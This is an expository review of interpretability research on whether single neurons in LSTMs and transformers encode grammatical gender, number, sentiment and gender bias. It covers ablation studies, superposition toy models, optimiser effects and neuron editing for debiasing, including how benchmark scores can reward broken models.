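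Even in this well-understood case, where the model uses the single unit, other units also carry grammatical number. Switching off either unit did little harm in short sentences such as "The boy greets the guy". When Lakretz and colleagues excluded both units, a linear classifier could still read the subject's number from the remaining units for several words, until the second noun's number replaced it. They identified ten of these short-range units. Switching off all ten damaged agreement in easy sentences significantly more than switching off random sets of ten.

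Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, report that the same kind of sparse mechanism appears in an Italian LSTM, for gender as well as number. They predicted that if the network has only one place to store a number over a long distance, it can't keep track of two subjects at once. In "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", it has to store the number of "boys" until "know", so it can't also store the number of "father" for "watches". On Italian sentences with this structure, the model's accuracy on the inner verb fell below chance, while people's stayed above it. I find this more convincing than another ablation because the researchers predicted the failure from the units before testing for it.

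### Masculine as the default

Removing the French gender units harmed feminine agreement far more than masculine agreement. Sukumaran and colleagues explain this with an idea from *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019), a study of the same English LSTM as the 2019 work on number. Jumelet and colleagues split each prediction into the part that comes from particular words and the part that comes from the network's bias terms, the constants it adds whatever the text. The bias terms alone favoured "he" over "she" in every test sentence. In the output layer, the constant is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", and this difference alone multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" by about five.

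Unambiguously gendered words can override this default. When a sentence mentioned two people using words such as "bride", the model preferred "he" in 1.2% of cases if both were women and in 100% if both were men. When the sentence instead mentioned two jobs stereotypically associated with women, the model still preferred "he" in 84.6% of cases.

Word frequency can't fully explain the gender default. It might contribute, since "he" was nearly four times as common as "she" in the training text. But singular was the default for verbs, even though the plural forms in the test were over five times as common as the singular ones.

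A default gender makes it easier for one unit to be enough to encode gender. If the model produces masculine forms when it has no other signal, it needs to store only "feminine". French also has no third gender, so the unit doesn't have to distinguish masculine nouns from genderless ones. According to the abstract of the French study, some units prefer default forms such as masculine nouns. Removing those units could still hurt feminine agreement more if the bias terms compensate for the loss on masculine nouns.

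The results for number fit this account but suggest a limit to it. Switching off the plural unit harms agreement even when both nouns are plural, whereas switching off the singular unit has little effect when both are singular. But with the singular unit off, accuracy on singular agreement falls to 54.2% if the second noun is plural, so the default isn't enough when the nouns conflict. Masculine agreement in French could fail in the same way if the second noun is feminine.

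### Changing gender in a translation

Researchers have had less success controlling gender through single units than finding it stored in them. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, trained LSTM systems to translate United Nations documents from English. In the encoder, which reads the English, they looked for units whose activations predicted a property of the translated word. They then changed those activations and counted how often the Spanish translation changed as intended.

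| Change | Units changed | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Changing more than five units didn't help with gender. Bau and colleagues suspect that the network spreads gender and number over more units than it does tense.

The low figure may have a simpler explanation. A Spanish verb has both a past and a present form, but most nouns have a fixed gender, so the system can often change the gender only by choosing another noun. In one example, the translation of "parties" changed from the feminine *partes* to the masculine *partidos*. Many nouns have no such alternative, so the change would fail even if one unit fully controlled gender.

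The successes should also be treated with some caution, because the researchers changed the tense in French and Chinese examples by setting activations to −20 and −50, far outside the range from −1 to 1 that an LSTM's hidden state can take.

Still, the encoder contains units related to gender. Unit 269 in one English-Spanish system is strongly positive on "islands", "activities" and "measures", whose Spanish translations are feminine, and strongly negative on "states", "principles" and "aspects", whose translations are masculine. The English words have no gender, so the encoder must have learned this distinction from translating them.

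### The sentiment neuron

The best-known single unit in a language model tracks sentiment, meaning whether a review is favourable. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, only to predict the next byte (roughly the next character). Yet a cut-off on one unit's value classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units. They took the small difference to suggest that this unit contained almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

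That conclusion doesn't follow, because the other units might contain the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) checked for this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by training classifiers without the sentiment neuron.

| Reviews | All units | Sentiment neuron only | All except the sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 88.52% | 91.87% |
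| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52% | 84.52% | 86.96% |
| Amazon | 91.38% | 88.33% | 90.72% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.46% | 91.77% |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly. On that dataset, Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 random units each, and most were more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone. Each random set had only a 2.4% chance of including that neuron, so its presence can't explain the result.

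However, they removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs and left the language model unchanged. Their result shows that other units carry sentiment too, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the sentiment neuron when it writes. Radford and colleagues have some evidence that it does. When they fixed the neuron at 1 or −1 during generation, the model wrote mostly favourable or unfavourable reviews, although some of the unfavourable ones contained favourable sentences. But steering the model this way doesn't show how much it normally relies on the neuron.

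The final state can also reflect the last few words more than the whole review. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of each Stanford test example, accuracy with all units fell from 92% to 52%. A gender unit with the same weakness would follow the most recent noun, as the short-range number units do, so a test for a gender unit needs sentences with an attractor.

### Would a transformer need such a unit?

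A transformer doesn't have to carry gender forward in the same way. When it reaches *est*, attention can take gender directly from the position of *robe*. This could explain why single units matter so much in LSTMs, while ablating single gender neurons in Pythia had little effect. The number units fit this explanation, since they matter mainly when the network has to carry information past other words. But that evidence compares sentences within one LSTM, and Sukumaran and colleagues leave open whether transformers have similar units.

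The need to carry gender forward also doesn't explain why one unit should do it. In *A LSTM language model learns Hindi-Urdu case-agreement interactions*, Ozaki, Bhatt and Dillon (2025) studied an LSTM with the same two-layer design. In Hindi-Urdu, case markers determine whether the verb agrees in gender with the subject, the object or neither. The model chose the right gender 81% of the time, and the researchers found that it encodes case along directions in its hidden state and retains that information through the sentence. They searched for directions rather than single units, so the model may also have a case unit. The gates could favour storing a feature in one unit, because a value spread over 200 units would need 200 forget gates to stay near 1 together, but none of these studies tests that idea.

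Model size is another possible explanation. The LSTMs have 1,300 units, while the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has 524,288 neurons. Ablating Pythia's French neuron had a much smaller effect in the larger of the two models tested. The Pythia neurons also tracked a different type of gender, the gender of people.

Some experiments on transformers are closer to the LSTM tests. According to Ozaki and colleagues, Hao and Linzen (2023) found that BERT encodes number in a subspace, a small set of directions, and that changing the representation there affects verb agreement. For grammatical gender, Antverg and Belinkov had to shift 50 hidden-state dimensions to change the gender of 37% of Spanish words. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to reproduce verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Those are about 0.04% of Llama's neurons, a smaller share than the LSTM's two units,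 which are 0.15% of its total. The Llama experiment tested which neurons are enough to preserve agreement, while the LSTM tests looked for single units that are necessary for it.

A fair comparison of an LSTM and a transformer would train both on the same French text. In *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning* (2024), Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina compared the two architectures on French gender. The LSTM scored 94.2% on gender agreement with familiar nouns, and two versions of the transformer scored 82.5% and 90.2%, although both transformers predicted text better overall. These scores measure the models' output, so they don't show how the models store gender.

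The next step would be to ablate every neuron in such a transformer, one at a time, on the sentences that revealed the French LSTM units. Researchers could also stop *est* from attending to *la robe*. If the model then failed to choose *bleue*, it had been getting the gender directly from the noun, as the explanation predicts. If it still chose *bleue*, the words in between must have carried the gender forward, and one of the neurons at those positions might be as critical as unit 1098.

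## Why would training put a concept on a single neuron?

Nobody assigned French gender to unit 1098, and nobody told Pythia which of its neurons should separate women from men. Both networks started with random weights, and training adjusted those weights to predict text better. When a concept nevertheless turns up on a single neuron, it is tempting to conclude that training gave the neuron this job. The reasoning goes like this:

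1. A layer can represent a feature along any direction in the space of its activations.
2. Hardly any of these directions lie close to a single neuron.
3. A direction that had nothing to do with the neurons would therefore almost never lie close to one.
4. The direction for gender does lie close to one.
5. So something in training favoured putting gender on a neuron.

Training can line features up with neurons for reasons other than how much the neuron helps the model handle gender. People often conclude that training favoured the neuron because of that help, but this needs a separate argument.

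### How unlikely is a match?

Each layer of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters has 16,384 neurons, so a direction in a layer is a list of 16,384 weights whose squares add up to 1. The overlap between the direction and a neuron, measured as a cosine, is the weight on that neuron. Its absolute value ranges from 0, if the direction doesn't include the neuron, to 1, if the direction consists of that neuron alone.

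In a random direction, the squared weights average 1/16,384, so a typical weight is 1/128, or about 0.008. The largest of 16,384 such weights is about 4.1 times the typical size:

$$|\cos|_{\max}\approx\frac{4.1}{\sqrt{16384}}=\frac{4.1}{128}\approx 0.03$$

The chance that a random direction has a cosine of at least 0.1 with any neuron in the layer is less than one in $10^{32}$. Testing 100 features in each of 32 layers gives 3,200 chances of a match, but the probability of finding even one is still less than one in $10^{28}$.

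A match between the gender direction and a single neuron calls for an explanation because we can list the neurons before looking at any data on gender. Any other specific direction would be just as improbable, but we wouldn't have singled it out in advance.

### High accuracy without alignment

The argument's weak point is the claim that the gender direction lies close to a single neuron's axis. Gurnee and colleagues measured how well single neurons separate women from men, which is different from measuring the cosine between the gender direction and a neuron's axis.

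One natural way to define the gender direction is to take the difference between the average activation on women and on men, $\Delta_i$, for every neuron in the layer. The cosine with neuron $i$ is then

$$\cos_i=\frac{\Delta_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j \Delta_j^2}}$$

The invented neuron from the earlier sections has a difference of 1.6, a d of 2.9 and an F1 of 0.93. Those numbers stay the same whatever the other neurons do, but the cosine doesn't:

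| The rest of the layer | Length of the gender direction | Cosine with the invented neuron |
|---|---|---|
| No other neuron differs between women and men | 1.6 | 1 |
| 199 other neurons differ by 1.6 too | 22.6 | 0.07 |
| All neurons differ by random amounts, typically 0.39 | 50 | 0.03 |

In the last row, gender lies along a random direction, and the invented neuron just happens to have the largest weight. A researcher who looked only at its F1 would think it was a dedicated gender neuron. This case is extreme, because a typical neuron in the layer would classify about 64% of the surnames correctly, and the averages for women and men would be 50 apart, while a single neuron's spread is about 0.55. Still, we can't rule it out from the best neuron's score alone. We would need to see how the other neurons in the layer score.

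The calculation also wrongly assumes that all directions are equally likely. Most neurons are close to zero on most tokens. If only 100 neurons were ever active on surnames, a random direction among those 100 would typically have a cosine of about 0.27 with one of them. Neurons that rise and fall together further reduce the number of independent directions.

However, this sparsity is specific to individual neurons, since few random mixtures of them would be near zero. ReLU also produces some sparsity without any training, because a neuron with random weights outputs zero about half the time. Some of the apparent alignment could therefore come from the architecture. A researcher could measure how much by running the same search on an untrained copy of the network, as Vig and colleagues did when they measured bias in a GPT-2 with random weights.

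### The random-basis test

A more direct test compares individual neurons with random mixtures of neurons. If individual neurons have no special connection with features, the best mixture should match a feature as well as the best neuron does.

Gurnee and colleagues compared single neurons with random mixtures of neurons in the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, which has 8,192 neurons per layer. They used 21 compound words, such as "social security", and tested whether a single activation could distinguish each one from word pairs that share only one of its parts. To make the mixtures, they multiplied a layer's activations by a random matrix, so each mixture was a random weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer. From each set, they kept the 100 neurons or mixtures whose mean activation differed most between the compound word and the other word pairs. They then trained a 1-sparse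 probe on each and compared the 50 best F1 scores on new examples, averaging the results for the mixtures over five random matrices.

Single neurons did better than mixtures in all the layers the researchers tested, 1 to 4. Probes that used several neurons also generally had a lower loss than probes that used the same number of mixtures. The researchers think the test understates the alignment, because telling "social security" from "social media" is easier than telling it from every other phrase.

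This is good evidence that the neurons' axes matter, but it doesn't show that each compound word has its own neuron. For a typical word, between one and five neurons scored clearly higher than the rest, and all of the top 50 still scored well. The neurons that respond to "social security" also respond to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of three of them separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. So the direction for "social security" seems to lie close to a small group of neurons, each of which also belongs to other groups.

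We can't assume that the same is true of gender, which Gurnee and colleagues looked for in people's names rather than fixed phrases. For their other features, they report a weaker test, which compares the best neurons in a layer with the same number of unselected random mixtures. Picking the best of 16,384 neurons is itself an advantage. In the last row of the table above, gender isn't aligned with any neuron, but the best neuron still has a d of 2.9, while a typical mixture has a d of 0.7.

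The test to look for would use the surnames to compare the best of 16,384 neurons with the best of 16,384 mixtures. If the noise in different neurons is independent and about equally large, the best neuron would have a d of about 2.9 whether only the invented neuron carried gender, 200 neurons carried it equally, or gender lay along a random direction. The best mixture would have a d of about 0.1 in the first case, 1.3 in the second and 2.9 in the third, so only the comparison with mixtures would distinguish the three cases.

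The closest result so far is on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where Arora and colleagues needed far fewer neurons than dimensions of the MLP's output. But the output is a different space from the neuron activations and has fewer dimensions, so they weren't comparing neurons with mixtures of the same neurons.

### Why sharing a neuron is costly

If features line up with neurons, the most likely reason is that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which can make two features that share neurons impossible to separate.

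Suppose the residual stream contains evidence that a person is a woman, $w$, and evidence that the person is royal, $r$. Each is 2 when the feature is present and 0 when it isn't. A layer has two ReLU neurons with a threshold of 1. Each neuron can respond to one feature, $\mathrm{ReLU}(w-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(r-1)$, or both neurons can mix the features, $\mathrm{ReLU}(w+r-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(w-r-1)$.

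| Person | $w$ | $r$ | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Actress | 2 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| King | 0 | 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Queen | 2 | 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

Later layers read neurons through weighted sums. With separate neurons, the first one already encodes gender, with 0 for the two men and 1 for the two women. With mixed neurons, no weighted sum gives those scores. The king must score 0, so the weight on the first mixed neuron has to be 0. The actress must score 1, so the weight on the second has to be 1. But those weights give the queen a score of 0, when she should score 1.

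Without ReLU, mixing the two features would do no harm. The two neurons would equal $w+r-1$ and $w-r-1$, and adding them would cancel $r$ and leave $2w-2$. ReLU can prevent this cancellation because it sets negative values to zero. A model that mixed the features would then predict "he" too often after "queen", and training would change the weights to reduce that error. It could do so by giving each feature its own neuron or, in a larger layer, by adding more mixed neurons. Interference therefore encourages dedicated neurons but doesn't guarantee them.

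### Dedicated dimensions in toy models

Separate neurons are only possible if there are enough of them. Elhage and colleagues studied what happens when there aren't, using small networks and invented data. Each input is a list of features, and each feature is usually zero. A network has to squeeze the list into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Errors count in proportion to the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

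$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

Representing another feature lowers the loss on that feature, but it raises the loss on others if they have to share dimensions.

A network with one dimension can store two features as $h=x_1-x_2$ and recover them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This works exactly when only one feature is present. When both are present with a value of 1, $h$ is 0 and the network loses both. Alternatively, the network can use the dimension for the first feature alone and always guess the average value of the second.

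If the features are independent, always 0 or 1, and present with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the losses are

$$L_{\text{shared}}=(I_1+I_2)\,p_1p_2,\qquad L_{\text{dedicated}}=I_2\,p_2(1-p_2)$$

If the second feature is rare, sharing is better whenever

$$\frac{I_1}{I_2}<\frac{1}{p_1}-1$$

A feature present 20% of the time would have a dimension of its own only if an error about it mattered more than four times as much as an error about the rare feature. For a feature present 2% of the time, the error would have to matter more than 49 times as much. A feature is therefore more likely to get a dedicated dimension when it is frequent or important.

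Elhage and colleagues varied how often the two features occurred and how important the second was, and trained ten networks at each setting. The networks either did not represent the second feature, represented it in superposition, or represented it alone on the dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp.

That network has no privileged basis, so the researchers added a ReLU to the middle layer to create real neurons. They used five neurons and ten features, with each feature 25% less important than the one before. For each frequency, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

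| How often each feature is present | What the five neurons represent |
|---|---|
| About half the time or more | One feature each |
| 20% to 50% | The three most important features have a neuron each, and the next three share two |
| 12% | One neuron represents a single feature, and four are shared |
| 5% to 8% | Eight features share all five neurons |
| 4% or less | Each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons |

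The middle layer's ReLU only makes this task harder. In another experiment, the networks had to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires a nonlinearity. With 100 features and 40 neurons, every neuron represented a single feature as long as each feature was present at least 30% of the time. At 1%, some neurons represented a single feature and others represented several, and the most important features tended to have their own neurons. At 0.1%, every neuron represented many features.

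The networks in this experiment used two neurons for a single feature, because the absolute value of $x$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. If $x$ were a gender scale, with women on the positive side and men on the negative side, there would be one neuron for women and another for men, much like the singular and plural units in the English LSTM.

Second, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, while its weaker ones would come from a mixture of features. A gender neuron like this would seem to respond only to gender if someone read only its top examples.

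### Is gender frequent and important enough?

These percentages suggest what to compare in a language model, but we can't apply them to one directly, because they depend on how many features compete for each neuron and how much those features vary in importance.

Information about gender probably reduces a language model's average loss far more than most facts do. Suppose that 1% of tokens are pronouns like "he" and "she", and that without this information the model would give the two equal probability. The information would then reduce the loss by about 0.69 ($\ln 2$) per pronoun, or 0.0069 per token on average. A person's birthplace might reduce the loss by 7 when it comes up, but if that happens once in a million tokens, the average reduction is only 0.000007. In this invented example, gender reduces the average loss about a thousand times as much as the birthplace.

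But that doesn't mean gender would have a neuron to itself. If it is present on only 2% of tokens, it would rarely coincide with an unrelated rare feature, so the two could share a neuron with almost no loss in performance. There would be no loss if they never occurred together. Gurnee and colleagues make this point about important features in general, and add that the rare features sharing a neuron would be especially hard to detect.

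The theory therefore predicts that a gender neuron shouldn't also respond to features that often accompany gender, such as royalty, occupation or nationality, but could well respond to something like Python code. A test on biographies wouldn't reveal a response to code.

In real models, several concepts may often share a neuron. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split the weights of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B into several directions without running any text through the models. They searched for directions that match a few tokens in the vocabulary very strongly and most others hardly at all. When they removed one of these directions from a neuron, the neuron stopped responding to certain inputs or promoting a certain concept, but the rest of its behaviour remained. So a neuron that tracks gender may also represent other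 things.

How clear the evidence for a concept is also matters. Gurnee and colleagues argue that compound words are easy to store in superposition because they are either present or not. Whether a text is in French depends on many small clues, so the model may represent it as a matter of degree, and slight interference from another feature could then be mistaken for weak evidence of French. Evidence of gender can be of either kind. The name "Mary" makes the gender clear almost at once, but after "Jordan" the model may have to combine several clues. By this argument, a dedicated neuron would be more useful in cases like "Jordan".

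Facts about people seem to get dedicated neurons only in the larger Pythia models, which is some indirect evidence that a concept's importance affects whether it gets a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues explain this with the quantization hypothesis, according to which models learn features in order of how much they reduce the loss, and larger models learn more of them. If so, a named person's gender is important enough to get a neuron in a large model, but not in a small one.

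### What "deliberately" can mean

When a model keeps gender on one neuron, this is a result of training rather than a deliberate choice by the model. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes write that a model "wants" to minimise interference, but they explain that this is shorthand, and that it would be more accurate to say that gradient descent selects for models with low expected loss.

At each step, gradient descent estimates how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, then adjusts every weight a little to lower the loss. This calculation doesn't refer to gender or compare possible arrangements of the finished network. If gender ends up on one neuron, it got there through many small changes, each of which reduced errors on some text.

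The claim that training gave a neuron the job of tracking gender can only mean that its weights have their present values because tracking gender lowered the loss. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Evolution produced both, but only the pumping helped animals survive. Similarly, a neuron may track gender because doing so lowered the loss, or as a side effect of something else that did.

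Training also doesn't favor any particular neuron within a layer. If we swap two neurons in a layer, together with their input and output weights, the model computes the same thing. Which one ends up tracking gender depends on the random starting weights and the order of the training text. So it makes little sense to ask why neuron 5,000 tracks gender rather than neuron 5,001, though we can still ask why any single neuron does.

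Researchers can test whether a gender neuron is an accident of one training run by training several networks and checking each for such a neuron. Sukumaran and colleagues did this with eight French LSTMs and found at least one critical unit in each, so a one-off accident is very unlikely in LSTMs. The seven Pythia models are a poor substitute for this test in transformers because they differ in size.

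### Placement by design

Developers can also choose where a network learns something. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduces a method of the same name, which attaches a mask to each piece of training data. During the backward pass, the mask multiplies the gradients in different parts of the network, usually by 0 or 1, so that only the chosen parts learn from that data. The forward pass stays the same.

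A developer could place gender on a particular neuron by labeling every "he" and "she" in the training text and letting the gradients from those tokens change only that neuron's weights. If the neuron then tracked gender, we would know that this restriction was the reason. The model might still learn gender elsewhere from unlabeled words such as "actress", so restricting the gradients wouldn't guarantee that only this neuron tracked gender.

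Another approach discourages spreading a feature across many neurons, without specifying which neuron should hold it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. A feature on 200 neurons needs at least 200 input weights and 200 output weights, while a feature on one neuron can need only two weights in total. If non-zero weights are scarce, training strongly favors concentrating each feature on few neurons.

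For a set of simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of each network that could still do the task. In the sparse models, this part was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. Removing it severely damaged performance, so the models depended on it.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. The ordinary models it uses for comparison include the smallest Pythia model.

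These experiments show that training conditions can change how concentrated a model's computation is. They also suggest that the pressure to concentrate computation is fairly weak in ordinary training. If interference alone were enough to give every feature its own neuron, forcing weights to zero wouldn't make such a difference.

### Could the optimiser be responsible?

Even if training did line gender up with a neuron, interference may not be the reason. Most language models are trained with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so the outcome of training depends on the choice of axes even where the network's structure favors none.

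Suppose the gradient for two weights is (1, 0.1). Plain gradient descent changes the first weight ten times as much as the second. Adam's first step changes both by the same amount, because it divides each gradient by its own size. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, let Adam take its first step, and rotate back, only the first weight changes. Plain gradient descent would take the same step with or without the rotation.

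This could explain why the residual stream has a slight bias toward its axes. But the effect de Varda and colleagues measured there is probably too small to produce a neuron that separates women from men almost perfectly. It could still add to the effect of the nonlinearity, and a random-basis test couldn't tell the two effects apart. Researchers would have to train the same network with a different optimiser to do that.

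A penalty on activations could have a similar effect. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy networks by adding the sum of all activations to the loss. A signal of length 1 adds 1 to this sum if it is on one neuron, but $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14, if it is spread evenly over 200. The penalty therefore strongly favours a single neuron, even if spreading the signal does no other harm.

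Such side effects can also make neurons harder to interpret. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that polysemantic neurons can arise incidentally from penalties of this kind or from noise, as well as from a shortage of dimensions. A neuron that responds to both gender and Python code might therefore be an accident of training rather than a way to fit more concepts into limited dimensions.

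### Could it be a neuron that nothing reads?

Gurnee and colleagues suggested that their gender neurons might only reflect a result that the model had computed earlier. It is worth asking how training could produce a neuron like that. In a plain MLP, the gradient for a neuron's input weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{in},i}}=\Big(w_{\text{out},i}\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\Big)\,\sigma'(z_i)\,x$$

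where $h$ is the residual stream after the layer and $z_i$ is the neuron's input before the nonlinearity. The term in brackets is the change in the loss when the neuron's activation increases slightly. If the neuron's output had never affected any prediction, this term would always have been zero, and training would have left the direction of the input weights as random as it was at the start.

Random input weights rarely produce a good gender neuron. The residual stream has 4,096 numbers, so even the best of 16,384 random neurons would have input weights with a cosine of only about 0.06 with the gender direction. Unless gender were one of the strongest signals in the stream, that neuron would respond mostly to other features. A neuron that cleanly separates women from men has therefore almost certainly affected the model's predictions at some point in training.

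Training may have shaped a neuron to track gender for some purpose other than choosing pronouns. For example, a neuron might raise the probability of "née" after a woman's surname. It would track women very well, but the model might not use it to choose between "he" and "she". Ablating it would hardly affect the few-shot classification that Gurnee and colleagues tested, which fits their null result. A researcher could check for this by ablating the neuron and measuring which tokens become harder to predict, including tokens that aren't pronouns.

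The neuron could also be left over from an earlier stage of training. It may have been useful until other parts of the model learned to do the same thing better. The Pythia release includes copies of the models saved at many points in training, so researchers could test whether ablating the neuron had a larger effect earlier in training.

### Could it be one copy among many?

A model might also have many neurons that track gender equally well. Training can favour this because averaging the neurons reduces noise. If two neurons with a d of 2.9 had independent noise, their average would have a d of about 4.1, and the model would confuse women and men less often. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model may use more neurons for a feature than a classifier needs, because a wider gap between the classes protects the feature from interference.

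Arora and colleagues found something similar for language in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model for the opposites of six words in nine languages (54 prompts) and calculated how much each neuron contributed to the answer. Hundreds of neurons strongly distinguished one language from the others, many of them perfectly, but they found no single neuron that controlled the language of the answer.

Luck can't explain so many perfect scores. There are about 26 million ways to choose six prompts out of 54, and the model has about 459,000 neurons, so a random neuron would rarely pick out exactly the six prompts in one language. A confound is more plausible, because one of the neurons that perfectly distinguished the English prompts has an automatic description about the word "Answer" and may respond to that word rather than to English. Some of the apparent copies may therefore be neurons for different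 words that appear in the same prompts. A search for gender neurons could similarly find one for "Mrs", one for "actress" and one for "her", all tracking gender in biographies.

In the same model, Arora and colleagues also found a neuron that had a large effect by itself. They gave the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2. This changed the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions, as from Austin to Texas in this example. So a large transformer can depend heavily on one neuron for one step of a task, even though it has hundreds of neurons for language.

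## Do the same neurons carry facts about gender and stereotypes?

A model may predict "she" after "sister" because of factual gender, and after "nurse" because of a stereotype. If separate neurons handled the two cases, a developer could switch off the ones for stereotypes, and the model would lose its bias about nurses but still predict "she" after "sister". This would take much less computation than retraining the model on less biased text. If the same neurons handle both, switching them off would reduce the bias but also make the model worse at English.

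### The case for editing neurons

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, looked for "social bias neurons" in BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. Their prompts had the form "The Gender of this lonely person is", followed by a blank. With 17 templates and 600 adjectives, they had 10,200 prompts for gender. They then used integrated gradients to divide the gap between the probabilities of "female" and "male" among the neurons:

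$$\mathrm{IG}^2=\bar a\int_0^1 \frac{\partial\,\big|P_{\text{female}}(\alpha\bar a)-P_{\text{male}}(\alpha\bar a)\big|}{\partial a}\,d\alpha$$

A neuron scores highly if it widens the gap, whichever gender it favours. In one test with negative adjectives, setting the selected neurons to zero narrowed the gap by 23%, and doubling their activations widened it by 29%. Random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons therefore influence the model's choice between genders, but they may not encode a stereotype. A neuron that makes the model more confident about gender in general would widen the gap after both "lonely person" and "sister".

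Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, used the same score to select neurons in newer models, covering four languages and seven kinds of bias, including gender. Switching off these neurons lowered the average bias score by 85% in Llama 3.1 8B, 26% in Olmo 3 7B and 22% in Gemma 3 4B. Switching off neurons chosen by how selectively they fire on biased text lowered it by only 1% to 20%.

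Yu and Ananiadou studied in more detail how the neurons work together. They built a dataset called CommonWords, with 100 words in each of five categories: traits, actions, professions, hobbies and colours. Each word appears in pairs of sentences such as "The nurse is a man" and "The nurse is a woman", and the researchers compared how well a model predicts the two. In Llama-2-7B, the male version was more likely in 97.5% of the pairs about traits, and they treat 50% as unbiased. The traits include "nurturing" as well as "ambitious", so this result looks more like the masculine default that Jumelet and colleagues found than a set of stereotypes.

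The "gender neurons" include the three in Llama-7B that respond differently to "nurse" and "guard". The neurons in layers 11 and 14 respond to the job title. An attention head in layer 18 then carries the information to the end of the sentence, where the neuron in layer 20 responds to it.

They also found "general neurons", which rank among the most important for gender but support almost everything the model does. Two of these are in layer 2 and are active on the special token that opens every text. When the researchers switched off these two, accuracy on a reading test fell from 63.5% to 31.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and accuracy on arithmetic fell from 51.9% to 7.5%. The model answered "3+5=" with 1. A neuron in layer 19 that promotes "eight" fell from 3.79 to 0.48, because later neurons depend on the early ones. The two neurons stayed in the top ten when the researchers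 averaged the scores over 1,000 sentences, so more data alone wouldn't have removed them.

The editing method is designed to avoid such neurons. It starts with 150 candidates: 50 MLP neurons and 50 elements of attention heads that contribute directly to the gendered answer, and 50 MLP neurons that activate those elements. It excludes candidates that act mainly at the first token. It then switches off each candidate in turn, measures the effect on CommonWords and on arithmetic, and selects 50 to edit. The table compares the results for Llama-7B with those of other methods.

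| Method | StereoSet (higher is better) | WinoGender (lower is better) | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.5 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 51.9% |
| Yu and Ananiadou's editing | 61.6 | 0.81 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| Editing the most active neurons | 62.8 | 1.16 | 31.5% | 7.2% |
| Editing with an older ranking | 70.4 | 0.73 | 28.5% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on reversed stereotypes | 65.3 | 0.63 | 55.5% | 54.2% |

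StereoSet and WinoGender are bias tests that the researchers didn't use to choose the neurons. The new method improved both scores without reducing the model's abilities, which none of the last three methods in the table did. But the improvement is modest, and in Llama-2-7B the StereoSet score didn't change. Two other tests of general ability gave similar results. None of these tests measures whether the edited model still chooses "she" after "sister".

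### When a broken model looks fair

The older ranking gave the best StereoSet score in the table, even though it almost destroyed the model's arithmetic. This can happen because the score combines two percentages:

$$\text{score}=L\times\frac{\min(S,\,100-S)}{50}$$

$L$ is how often the model prefers a meaningful sentence to a nonsensical one, and $S$ is how often it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. A model with an $L$ of 90 and an $S$ of 67.5 would score 58.5, the same score as the unedited Llama. If damage lowered $L$ to 80 and $S$ to 56, the model would prefer meaningful sentences less often, but its score would rise to 70.4 because its answers would be closer to an even split between the stereotype and its opposite.

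The WinoGender score is the difference between how well the model predicts two sentences that differ in gender, so a model that predicts both equally badly gets a perfect 0. When Yu and Ananiadou switched off the most active neurons in Llama-2-7B, the score fell from 1.02 to 0.08. Using the older ranking instead lowered it to 0.14. These were by far the largest improvements they found for that model, but in both cases accuracy on arithmetic fell from 55% to zero.

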